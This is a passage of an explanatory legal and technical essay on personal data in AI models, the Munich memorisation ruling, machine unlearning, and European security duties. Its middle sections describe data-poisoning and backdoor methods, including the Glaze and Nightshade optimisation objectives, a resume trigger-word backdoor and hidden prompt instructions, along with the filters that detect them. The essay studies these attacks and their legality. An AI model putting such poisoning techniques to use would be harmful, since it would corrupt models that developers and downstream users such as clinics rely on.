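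Whether a model is classed as containing personal data matters to anyone who buys one that its developer trained unlawfully. In Hamburg's view, the developer's breach does not affect the buyer. The EDPB holds that a hospital should appropriately check whether the training was lawful before it deploys a model that still contains personal data. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

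In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. If that reasoning extends to models, the same model file could be personal data for its developer but not for some customers.

EU governments have since proposed changes to the GDPR, and on 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new Article 88bis would let developers train and run AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use has been disputed. The proposal would make training easier to justify without deciding whether the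 finished model contains anyone's data. noyb (2026), a privacy campaign group, calls the change a "digital expropriation" and says the right to object mentioned in the text would apply anyway. The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament is not expected to settle its position before February 2027.

### Song lyrics in a Munich court

The most detailed European ruling on memorisation concerns copyright. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I largely ruled in GEMA's favour. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

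OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions about the words of each song and received recognisable versions. The court held that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. OpenAI argued that users can provoke almost any output, and demonstrated this with 13 riddles whose answers, put together, formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddles only showed how different they were from GEMA's simple questions.

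The court then held that the lyrics were reproduced in the model itself as well as in its answers, even though nobody could point to a separate file inside the model. An MP3 is still a copy although it discards part of the recording, and some image formats scatter a picture's information across the file. The EU's copyright exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copies made to prepare an analysis, not complete works that remain in the model's parameters afterwards.

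The ruling is not final, and HLC's case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court. The Munich Regional Court I reached a similar conclusion about the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. But a week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model that stores no works is not an infringing copy.

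The Munich findings contradict Hamburg's account of what a model stores, but they do not settle the data protection question. In copyright law, a work counts as reproduced even if only someone with full access to the parameters could make it perceptible. The GDPR test depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use, and is harder to satisfy. The case also shows a limit on protecting people through copyright. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the court dismissed claims that wrongly attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights.

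### Access, correction and erasure

The GDPR gives people the right to get a copy of their data, correct errors in it and, under certain conditions, have it erased. Even Hamburg's data protection authority accepts that these rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. If the model itself is personal data, the rights also apply to its parameters, where they are difficult to carry out.

A developer cannot answer an access request by handing over the model, since that could expose other people's data. The developer could instead search the training data for the person's name and report what the model produces about them. Veale and colleagues thought the duty to disclose where data came from and who received it might be more useful, because it would let people trace models as companies sell them on.

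A chatbot can produce a false statement by combining true facts from its training data, which makes the error harder to correct because the developer has no faulty record to fix. *Generative AI and data protection* describes a complaint that noyb filed in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave incorrect information about a person. OpenAI had not corrected the information or answered a request to disclose what data it held.

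The cleanest form of erasure is to remove the record and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Developers can reduce the cost by splitting the data in advance and training a separate model on each part, so that they need to retrain only one, but this makes the combined system less accurate. Machine unlearning usually means adjusting the finished model instead. A simple version looks for parameters that

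minimise: (average loss on the data to keep) − λ · (average loss on the data to forget)

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, and λ sets the strength of this effect. If λ is too large, the model gets worse overall, and if it is too small, the text can still be recovered. In a 2024 study of unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness, Zhang and colleagues found that the models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the team stored the parameters with less precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 per cent, because unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding erased the changes.

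Deleting some people's data may also put other people's privacy at risk. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that removing the records most exposed to membership inference left other, previously safe records exposed. Developers can avoid some of these problems by removing duplicates before training or by using differential privacy to limit the influence of each record.

An output filter blocks certain answers without changing the model's parameters. Veale and colleagues describe how Google handles the right to be forgotten in a similar way, removing links from search results instead of retraining its search model. A filter is quick and protects against casual questions, and it may satisfy Hamburg's interpretation. But the company must keep the person's name to block it, and may also block answers about everyone else with that name. A filter that looks for exact text also misses paraphrases.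 Under the EDPB's test, a filter counts in the developer's favour but cannot make a model anonymous on its own, because regulators must also consider someone with direct access to the parameters. By the same logic, unlearning would satisfy an erasure request only if it made recovering that person's data very unlikely even for someone who has the model file.

Personal details memorised by a language model may be protected even if they were already public. In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that public availability does not remove data from the protection of Article 8. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), it accepted an order requiring a newspaper to anonymise an old online article about a driver who had caused a fatal accident and had since been rehabilitated. If a developer trained a model on the original article, the driver's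 name could remain in the model's parameters after the newspaper had removed it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could filter its outputs or retrain it, but if it has published the parameters, anyone who downloaded them can keep the old version.

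## Attacks used by people to protect their own rights

Because personal data is so hard to remove from a trained model, some people alter theirs before a developer can collect it. They use the same methods as fraudsters and propagandists. Artists make small changes to their pictures, people under surveillance disguise their faces, and opponents of scraping (the automated copying of websites) publish text meant to spoil the models trained on it.

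### A false style

Anyone with a home computer can train an image generator to imitate a living artist. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this takes about 20 pictures and 20 minutes of fine-tuning. Of the roughly 1,200 people surveyed for the paper, nearly all of them artists, 97 per cent expected such imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure. Of those who posted work online, 53 per cent expected to post less or take work down, and more than half of these thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

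The team built Glaze so that artists could keep posting. An image generator learns from features, a list of numbers that describes a picture's content and style, and it links words, such as an artist's name, to those numbers. If F is the part of the generator that calculates the features, Glaze looks for a small change δ to the artwork x:

minimise over δ: | F(x + δ) − F(a) |², while the visible change stays below a limit p

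Here a is a copy of x that software has repainted in another style. For example, if x is a watercolour of a fox, a could be the same fox in a cubist style. People still see a watercolour when they look at the altered version of x, but its features are close to those of a cubist painting. A model fine-tuned on such pictures links the artist's name to the wrong style. The search for the alteration resembles the search for an adversarial example, but the altered picture is a form of poison because it takes effect in training.

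In the Glaze team's surveys, 93 per cent of artists rated the protection as successful, and 87.2 per cent did so even when it covered only a quarter of an artist's online work. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports much weaker protection. Simply replacing the Glaze team's fine-tuning program with a standard one reduced its effect. The researchers then added random noise to protected pictures and ran them through an upscaler, a program that enlarges images and restores detail. Models trained on these pictures could produce imitations as good as those made from unprotected work. The researchers used paid online workers to judge the results because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed the tools' limits.

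The Glaze team responded with a new version that resists these attacks. But a picture that someone has already downloaded keeps its old protection, so the artist has to anticipate every method a forger might later use to remove it.

Forgers no longer need special software to remove protections from images. In a study of six ways to protect images, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked general image-editing models to remove noise from pictures protected with Mist, a tool similar to Glaze. When they trained a generator on protected Van Gogh paintings, a classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3 per cent of the generated images. When they trained it on the cleaned paintings, this rose to 74.6 per cent. Newer and larger models generally removed protections better, so old protections will probably keep getting weaker.

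Protection also varies from picture to picture. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, tested six other methods on 300 artworks. They set the pass mark where human raters thought about half the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When every picture had the same setting, 17.8 per cent of artworks fell below it on one measure of style, including almost half of the quarter that were hardest to protect. Choosing a setting for each picture cut the overall figure to 3.8 per cent without making the changes to the pictures more visible on average. Strong cleaning still removed most of the protection, so the method may be most useful for warning artists which pictures not to post.

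### A false concept

Glaze protects one artist from people who fine-tune a model on her work. Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is designed to damage the general model that everyone uses. Both tools make small changes to an image so that its features, as a model computes them, resemble those of a different image. Nightshade might alter an accurately captioned photograph of a dog so that its features resemble those of an artificial picture of a cat. A model trained on enough of these altered pictures draws cats when someone asks for dogs.

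In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested a data poisoning attack on four image generators. The attack succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time with 50 poisoned images, and more than 84 per cent of the time with 200. A simpler attack, which gave cat pictures dog captions, needed 500 to 1,000 images. Poisoning one concept also damaged related ones. In one model, 200 poisoned images caused a 94 per cent failure rate for the closest concepts, such as "puppy" for "dog", but only 5 per cent for distant ones. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each made the model bad at drawing almost anything.

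These small numbers come from small training runs. One model was trained on a million images, of which about 2,260 on average related to each concept. The other three had already been trained on hundreds of millions of images, but the team mixed the poison into an update of only 100,000 images. The first model needed poison equal to about 2 per cent of the clean images related to the concept, and this amount grew in proportion to their number. Backdoors in language models, by contrast, took a nearly constant number of documents. The difference is probably because clean pictures of dogs conflict directly with the poison. In a public dataset of 600 million images, about 624,000 relate to dragons. If the 2 per cent ratio held at that scale, artists would need roughly 12,500 poisoned dragon images.

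They would also have to get past filters. Shan and colleagues tried several, and none reduced the attack's success by more than about 6 percentage points. Two years later, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. Anyone can download Nightshade, so they used such tools to make poisoned examples and trained a network to recognise what the tools add. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the network reconstructs the added pattern, δ̂, and subtracts it:

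x_clean = x − δ̂

Shan and colleagues argued that poisoning would help artists even if a company detected it, because the company would leave the poisoned pictures out of its training data. LightShed weakens that argument, since a company can now clean the pictures and use them. However, LightShed failed to remove Mist effectively in Pleimling and colleagues' test.

People have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. The download count doesn't measure how many altered pictures ended up in training data, and there is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator.

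### A hidden face

The Chicago laboratory first tried the idea on faces, releasing Fawkes in 2020. Fawkes alters a person's photographs so that their features resemble someone else's. If a company scrapes the photographs and trains a facial recognition model on them, the model will associate the wrong features with the person's name and should then fail to recognise them on camera. In the original tests, Fawkes prevented recognition at least 95 per cent of the time, and every time against three commercial services.

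Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed in 2021 that a company could defeat cloaks, which alter photographs to mislead facial recognition, by training on altered photographs or waiting for a better model. Most current systems compare two faces directly, so one unaltered picture on a friend's page may be enough to identify someone. Cloaks against deepfakes can also be defeated. Pleimling and colleagues removed one called UnGANable, and when they redesigned it to resist their method, the new version withstood removal on only 17 per cent of a small set of images.

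Make-up and clothing can be used as evasion attacks, which work at the moment of filming. Thomson, an Australian media researcher, describes how artists designed make-up with jagged lines and asymmetric curves after authorities used face recognition on legitimate protesters. The best-known designs targeted an older kind of face detector. In 2020 Xu and colleagues printed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from YOLOv2, a program that detects people in images, in 57 per cent of physical tests. Detecting a person is a different task from recognising a face, and the T-shirt leaves the face uncovered. It is unclear whether any patterned clothing works on the cameras police use now. The phone patterns and forehead patches that fooled newer systems are too conspicuous for everyday use.

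Protesters have good reason to want protection from face recognition. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found violations of Articles 8 and 10 after Moscow police used face recognition to locate a man who had held a peaceful solo demonstration. A mask would protect a protester more reliably than an adversarial pattern, but it may be illegal. France has banned face coverings in public since April 2011, and the Court upheld that law in *S.A.S. v. France* (2014).

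### Strength in small numbers

One person's altered data rarely changes a large model. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how many people have to act together. Suppose freelancers want a job platform to rate them as qualified database administrators. They agree to put an unusual dash in their résumés and to give themselves that label. If the platform's model fits its data as well as possible, then

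success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · Δ · ξ

Success is the share of résumés that get the label once someone adds the dash. α is the group's share of all users, and ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the dash. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those ordinary résumés point to a different label. The group succeeds if its members far outnumber the outsiders who already use the dash, however large the platform is. If the group has 25 members among 25,000 users and the dash already appears in one ordinary résumé in 10,000, members outnumber those outsiders by about ten to one, and success is at least 90 per cent.

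This is technically a backdoor, but Hardt and colleagues consider it legitimate because the workers are pursuing their own interests with their own data. The researchers tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from real freelancers, using a language model that assigned IT skills. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5 per cent of the training data, was enough to control the model's answers.

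Workers often cannot choose their own labels, just as benefit applicants cannot write the caseworker's decision. When the group could change only the text, it had to alter about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the desired label, or 1 to 5 per cent of the whole dataset. Even then, it could not reliably get the model to rank that label first.

The theory also covers groups that want a model to ignore something, such as a sensitive trait. Each member submits the label that would be most likely if the trait were unknown. The less the trait affects the labels, the smaller the group can be. This could reduce discrimination, but only if members control their own labels and have good information about everyone else's.

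Organising a group is harder than choosing how to alter the data. Outsiders can copy the tactic without having helped, so joining may not seem worthwhile. If the burden of joining equals a fifth of the full benefit and outsiders get half of what members gain, joining is worthwhile only when the success rate exceeds 0.2 / (1 − 0.5), or 40 per cent. Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success rate fell from nearly 100 to nearly 25 per cent when a second group acted at the same time. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) found that groups may have an advantage on large platforms, where the same share of users amounts to more members, who can pool more data to plan their strategy.

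### Poisoned text as protest

Some opponents of AI want to make the models worse for everyone. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that send AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect training text, to pages of faulty material. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), people involved in developing AI conceived the project. Futurism reports that a source told The Register its members work for major US AI companies. In a statement of purpose discussed on the forum page *Poison Fountain*, the members agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and say they intend to damage such systems. One forum user saw the project as a way to make companies pay for data, but another replied that the site simply opposes AI.

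Others in the movement want to flood the web with misleading AI-generated text, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. No public evidence shows that these efforts have made a deployed model worse. Supporters cite the 250-document result, but the backdoor in that study worked only when its trigger appeared. TechRadar adds that companies filter and review their data.

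Stories about fooled chatbots are weak evidence too. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and named himself the winner. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours, too soon for retraining, so they almost certainly found the page by searching the web. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such tricks are effective resistance, since companies fix individual weaknesses and their tools keep improving.

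### When is poisoning justified?

Artists have few other ways to refuse the use of their work in AI training. Companies can choose whether to follow opt-out lists and instructions to crawlers, and Shan and colleagues point out that artists cannot reliably check whether a company obeyed them. Lawsuits take years. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises authors' moral and material interests in their work, and the European Court of Human Rights treats intellectual property as a possession under Protocol No. 1. But copyright does not protect an artist's style, which Glaze tries to protect.

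Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's creators, writes in Communications of the ACM that the tool is meant to make unlicensed training so risky that companies pay for data instead. This strategy depends on harming the company, but it also harms people who use the model. If faulty code from Poison Fountain reached a small developer's model, a clinic might install software with a security flaw. According to TechRadar, specialised systems in hospitals and banks are more exposed because they often use narrower data and fewer checks. Large companies can afford better filters, so an arms race between poisoning tools and filters may hurt their smaller competitors most.

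In Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), academics at Monash University argue that poisoning can be ethical when companies violate people's rights with state approval, though they accept that it could add to the harms it opposes. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could stabilise a constitutional system. Rawls meant, however, a public act by people willing to accept the legal consequences. Anonymous poisoning does not fit that description, but an artist who openly says her pictures contain Nightshade comes closer. Her warning also lets careful developers avoid the pictures.

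### Should the law ask about motives?

Liability under computer crime laws depends on what a person intended and whether they had permission, but generally not on their motive. Article 5 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) covers intentionally and seriously hindering a computer system "without right", including by inputting data. Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information.

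It is unclear how these laws apply to someone who publishes a poisoned file on their own website, since an AI company chooses to copy it. The use of Glaze is the easiest to defend, because the artist alters only her own picture and wants attempts to imitate her work to fail. The people behind Poison Fountain have said they want to cause damage, which would help a prosecutor prove intent.

A general exemption for data poisoning done with good motives would be easy to abuse. A propagandist could claim to be protesting against Western technology, and courts would have to decide which causes deserve protection. But a ban on all poisoning would cover Silverer, a tool that Monash University and the Australian Federal Police made to protect personal photographs from deepfakes.

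The legality of an attack could instead depend on whose data a person altered and who was likely to suffer. EU copyright law already offers a starting point. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not expressly reserved that use. If an artist reserves her rights in a form that crawlers can read and then applies Nightshade, a company that respects her choice will not collect the poisoned images. Without that reservation, she may harm a company that is copying her work lawfully.

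Motive could still affect the penalty. In *Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the convictions of farmers who had blocked major roads in protest, partly because the sentences were lenient. By analogy, a state could punish protesters who knowingly put faulty code into hospital software, but it would have to show that the sentence was proportionate.

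## Legal duties to protect AI systems against attack

Criminal law can punish someone who poisons a model, but only if the police find out who did it. In Europe, binding regulations also require organisations that build and use AI systems to prepare for attacks, and voluntary guidance advises them to do so. The most specific of these rules, Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, did not yet apply in December 2026.

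### Rating the harm an attack could do

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lists risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely. Under factor B.4.1, assessors consider what malicious people could gain from the system and how adversarial attacks, data poisoning, model inversion or data breaches could affect people, democracy or the rule of law.

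They then rate each possible harm on its probability and on three variables that together make up its severity. Scale is how serious the harm would be, scope is how many people it would affect and for how long, and reversibility is how far those people could get back to where they were.

Suppose the temporary worker has planted false refusals in the benefits office's files. In the earlier example, poisoning raised the number of eligible people wrongly refused in the targeted group from 60 to 90. If those are yearly figures, the attack causes 30 more people to be wrongly refused each year, or 120 over four years if the office keeps retraining on the same files and nobody finds the forgeries.

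For the inversion attack, suppose the office prints exact scores on its decision letters and a copy of the model leaks. A landlord has seen a tenant's letter, which gives a score of 0.71, and knows all the facts about her that the model uses except whether she is disabled. He runs the model twice with her details. It returns 0.71 when she is entered as disabled and 0.62 when she is not, so he learns that she is disabled.

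| Variable | Poisoning | Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Loss of rent money, possibly of a home | Disclosure of a disability, possibly followed by discrimination |
| Scope | 30 more households a year, all in one group | Few people per attacker, but anyone who received a score is exposed |
| Reversibility | Back payments replace the money but not a lost home | Almost none, because the landlord cannot unlearn the fact |
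| Probability | Depends on how many people can change the files | Depends on whether the model leaks and who sees the letters |

The Council of Europe leaves users free to choose how to combine the ratings. An office might multiply the number of people harmed by the probability. If it puts the chance of the poisoning attack at 1 per cent a year, the expected harm is

0.01 × 30 = 0.3 wrongful refusals a year

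That is small compared with the 60 wrongful refusals the clean model makes in the same group every year. The comparison justifies working on ordinary errors first, but not ignoring the attack. The 1 per cent is a guess, because hardly any data exist on such attacks, and the true figure could rise sharply once someone discovers how easy the files are to change. Multiplication also doesn't show who bears the harm. The Council of Europe suggests giving weight to grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. An office could also decide that any serious and irreversible harm needs a safeguard, however unlikely it seems.

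Under the method, the first choice is to avoid the harm, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position and, as a last resort, compensating them. The office could block the landlord's attack by printing only the decision in its letters, because both scores are above the 0.5 threshold and would produce the same letter. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal could still ask for her score. To guard against poisoning, the office could log every change to a file and keep a set of verified test records that the digitising firm never handles.

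HUDERIA is voluntary, and an office that uses it may rate every risk as low with no outside check. The Council of Europe also states that the method's supporting materials set no minimum standards. The materials may still matter in court, because a state's responsibility under the European Convention on Human Rights can depend on whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a risk. An office would find it harder to claim ignorance of data poisoning when the organisation behind that Convention has published a checklist that names it.

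### A treaty that is not yet in force

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention requires risk assessments, which states can carry out using HUDERIA, the Council's own method, or another method of their choice.

Its article on reliability, Article 12, comes closest to a duty to resist attacks. States must take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable AI systems and trust in their outputs, and these measures "could include" requirements on quality and security. This wording leaves governments much choice. Article 11 requires effective protection of privacy and personal data, which would cover leaks from a model. Article 16 requires states to have AI systems assessed repeatedly for their effects on rights and to ensure that someone acts on the results.

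The provisions on remedies are more concrete. As the Council of Europe summarises them, people affected by an AI system must be able to get enough information to challenge both a decision and the use of the system, and must be able to complain to a competent authority. For the refused mother, information about the training data could be the most useful. But the treaty does not specifically require an office to tell her that someone has attacked its model.

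The treaty covers public authorities and private companies acting for them, so it would apply to the benefits office and the firm that digitises its files. For other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act.

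States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty's duties might therefore not apply to a poisoned model that an intelligence service uses to pick people for surveillance, but Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights still would.

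The treaty is not in force, though some websites say it is. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a government list, showed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed, and France was not listed in its own name. These records contradict an update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), which reports that countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025.

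The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to eucrim's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so it was not in force in December 2026.

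### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, directly addresses the attacks described in the earlier sections. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses and change how they are used, what they produce or how well they work. Technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The article also lists the attacks that these solutions must address "where appropriate".

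"High-risk" refers mainly to uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, screening job applicants, certain police uses of face recognition, and helping judges research and interpret the law. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also qualify. A general chatbot that repeats propaganda usually does not qualify, nor does a tool that helps review scientific papers. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity.

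The duty falls on the provider, which is the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A public authority can be a provider. The benefits office trains its own model, so it would have to meet Article 15(5) itself. If it bought a finished system, the seller would be the provider and the office would be a "deployer", with lighter duties such as following the instructions and monitoring how the system works.

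The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a hacker better than it fits the temporary worker, whose employer has a contract with the office and who has permission to edit the files. But she does not have permission to falsify them, so a court could treat her as unauthorised in that respect. The court could also rely on the third sentence, which covers attempts to manipulate training data without specifying who makes them. The Act's purpose supports the broader reading, because insiders are among the people best placed to poison a public body's records.

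The text names data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, "confidentiality attacks" and "model flaws". It does not name prompt injection, though a hidden instruction in a résumé is arguably an adversarial example, since it is an input designed to make a model go wrong. Model inversion and membership inference would count as confidentiality attacks. But they do not alter a system's use, outputs or performance, so the first sentence does not clearly cover them. Protection against them may depend entirely on the third sentence, which requires measures only "where appropriate".

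Those two words leave the provider to decide which measures its system needs. The law firm Lewis Silkin observed in 2024 that the Act does little to explain the attacks or indicate what might be appropriate. An office could reasonably skip adversarial training for a model that reads only typed numbers, but having no check on who can change training records would be much harder to justify. Cases between these two are open to dispute, such as whether an employer must convert every résumé to an image to remove white text when only about one in 1,400 contains a hidden instruction. The provider of a benefits system also checks its own compliance, because the Act does not require an outside body to test the system first.

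The measures listed in Article 15(5), to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control" attacks, apply both before and after an attack. If forged records reach the benefits model, the office should be able to notice them, stop using the model, remove the records and limit the damage while it retrains. This helps applicants when prevention fails, but Article 15(5) does not require the office to reopen their cases.

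Article 15(5) was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 15. Lawmakers wanted to give businesses time to work with technical standards, many of which were unfinished. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, so some people applying for benefits could wait well beyond December 2027 for this protection.

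### The standards that fill in the detail

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard numbered prEN 18282, is meant to turn Article 15(5) into requirements that an engineer can follow. A provider would describe the system and its surroundings, then identify the system's vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them, and decide which risks matter. It would choose measures against each type of attack, test them and document the results. The tests would cover resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality, and the provider would have to state what it assumes an attacker knows.

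The draft settles some questions that the Act leaves open. It defines confidentiality attacks to include model inversion, membership inference and copying a model. It covers direct and indirect prompt injection, and its definition of data poisoning includes material that a system retrieves during use, such as the propaganda pages that chatbots find in a web search. Its definition of an adversarial example is narrower, because the change to a normal input must be small. Patterned glasses change a small part of a picture a great deal, so it is debatable whether they fit this definition.

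The term "appropriate" remains flexible. A provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may use another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also states that it does not guarantee protection against every attack. This is realistic, because adaptive attacks have often defeated published defences, but it means that a successful attack will not prove that the provider broke the rules.

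The draft and HUDERIA also differ in whose harm they emphasise. A note to the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk refers to harm to an organisation, whereas HUDERIA starts from harm to people. The draft's introduction does mention fundamental rights, and CEN-CENELEC intends providers to use the draft with other standards. But an office that used only the draft might give the forged refusals low priority, since they do the office very little harm.

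Members of the standards bodies could comment on the draft from May to July 2026. Its catalogue entry listed this enquiry as the latest stage and gave 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date, which leaves little time to deal with the comments. A system that meets a standard is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act only once the EU cites that standard in its Official Journal, so publication alone would not change anyone's legal position. After citation, a claimant or regulator would have to show why compliance with the standard was not enough.

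ETSI, another European standards body, published EN 304 223 in January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI in general, not only high-risk systems, and builds on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. They include documenting where training data came from, which would help an office trace forged records. Organisations can use the standard now, but following it does not create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act.

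### Data protection duties that already apply

The GDPR's security duty has applied since 2018 and covers AI systems that process personal data. Article 32 requires measures appropriate to the risk, including those that protect the confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of systems. It binds the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and any processor that handles data on its behalf. Here the office is the controller and the digitising firm is a processor, so both must protect the files.

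A controller must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell them without undue delay, with some exceptions. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour notification deadline to 96 hours and requiring notifying the authority only when the risk is high. These changes were not yet law in December 2026. They would matter for AI attacks because an office that has just found odd records may not know whether they harmed anyone, and could more easily conclude that it need not report them.

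The GDPR's definition of a breach includes the unlawful alteration of personal data, as well as its loss or disclosure. The temporary worker therefore caused a breach if she changed real families' files from "approved" to "refused". It is less clear whether there was a breach if she invented families, because she altered no real person's data.

The mother may get no notice in either case. The breach affected the data of people who applied years ago, whose files were altered. Her own application is accurate. She lost her benefit because a model trained on the altered files gave her a low score, and the GDPR's notification rules were not written for that kind of injury.

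For inversion, the answer depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data, and European authorities disagree about that. If it does, a leak of the model file is a breach. If it does not, the office may have nothing to report, even though the landlord can use the leaked file on his own computer to infer a tenant's disability. The office would probably never find out.

Notification rules in the United States are narrower in some respects. Every state has a breach law, but these laws typically cover only listed types of information, such as social security numbers, and mostly apply when someone obtains the data. California's, for example, applies to unauthorised acquisition, so altering benefit records without copying them would not normally trigger it. The main federal reference on security against adversarial attacks is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's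 taxonomy, which is guidance and not law. The law firm Lewis Silkin suggested in 2024 that European companies use it to work out what Article 15(5) might require. The firm also noted the institute's warning that AI developers have no foolproof defence.

### What the injured person can find out

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days of establishing that the system caused the incident or probably did. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a poisoned benefits model would probably count, but the provider would report it to the authority, not to the people who were refused benefits.

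The first organisation to learn of an attack is therefore usually the one with the most to lose from admitting it. A regulator may find out next. The mother depends on one of them, a journalist or a whistleblower to tell her.

The mother can ask questions herself. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. That right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but in *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court had held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if someone else draws strongly on it. The mother's case might fall within that rule if a caseworker with forty files signs whatever the model recommends.

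She might learn from the explanation that her district lowered her score, but not whether the link between district and refusal came from forged files, prejudiced officials or real differences between applicants. Someone would have to compare the training records with the original paper files to find that out.

### What she would have to prove

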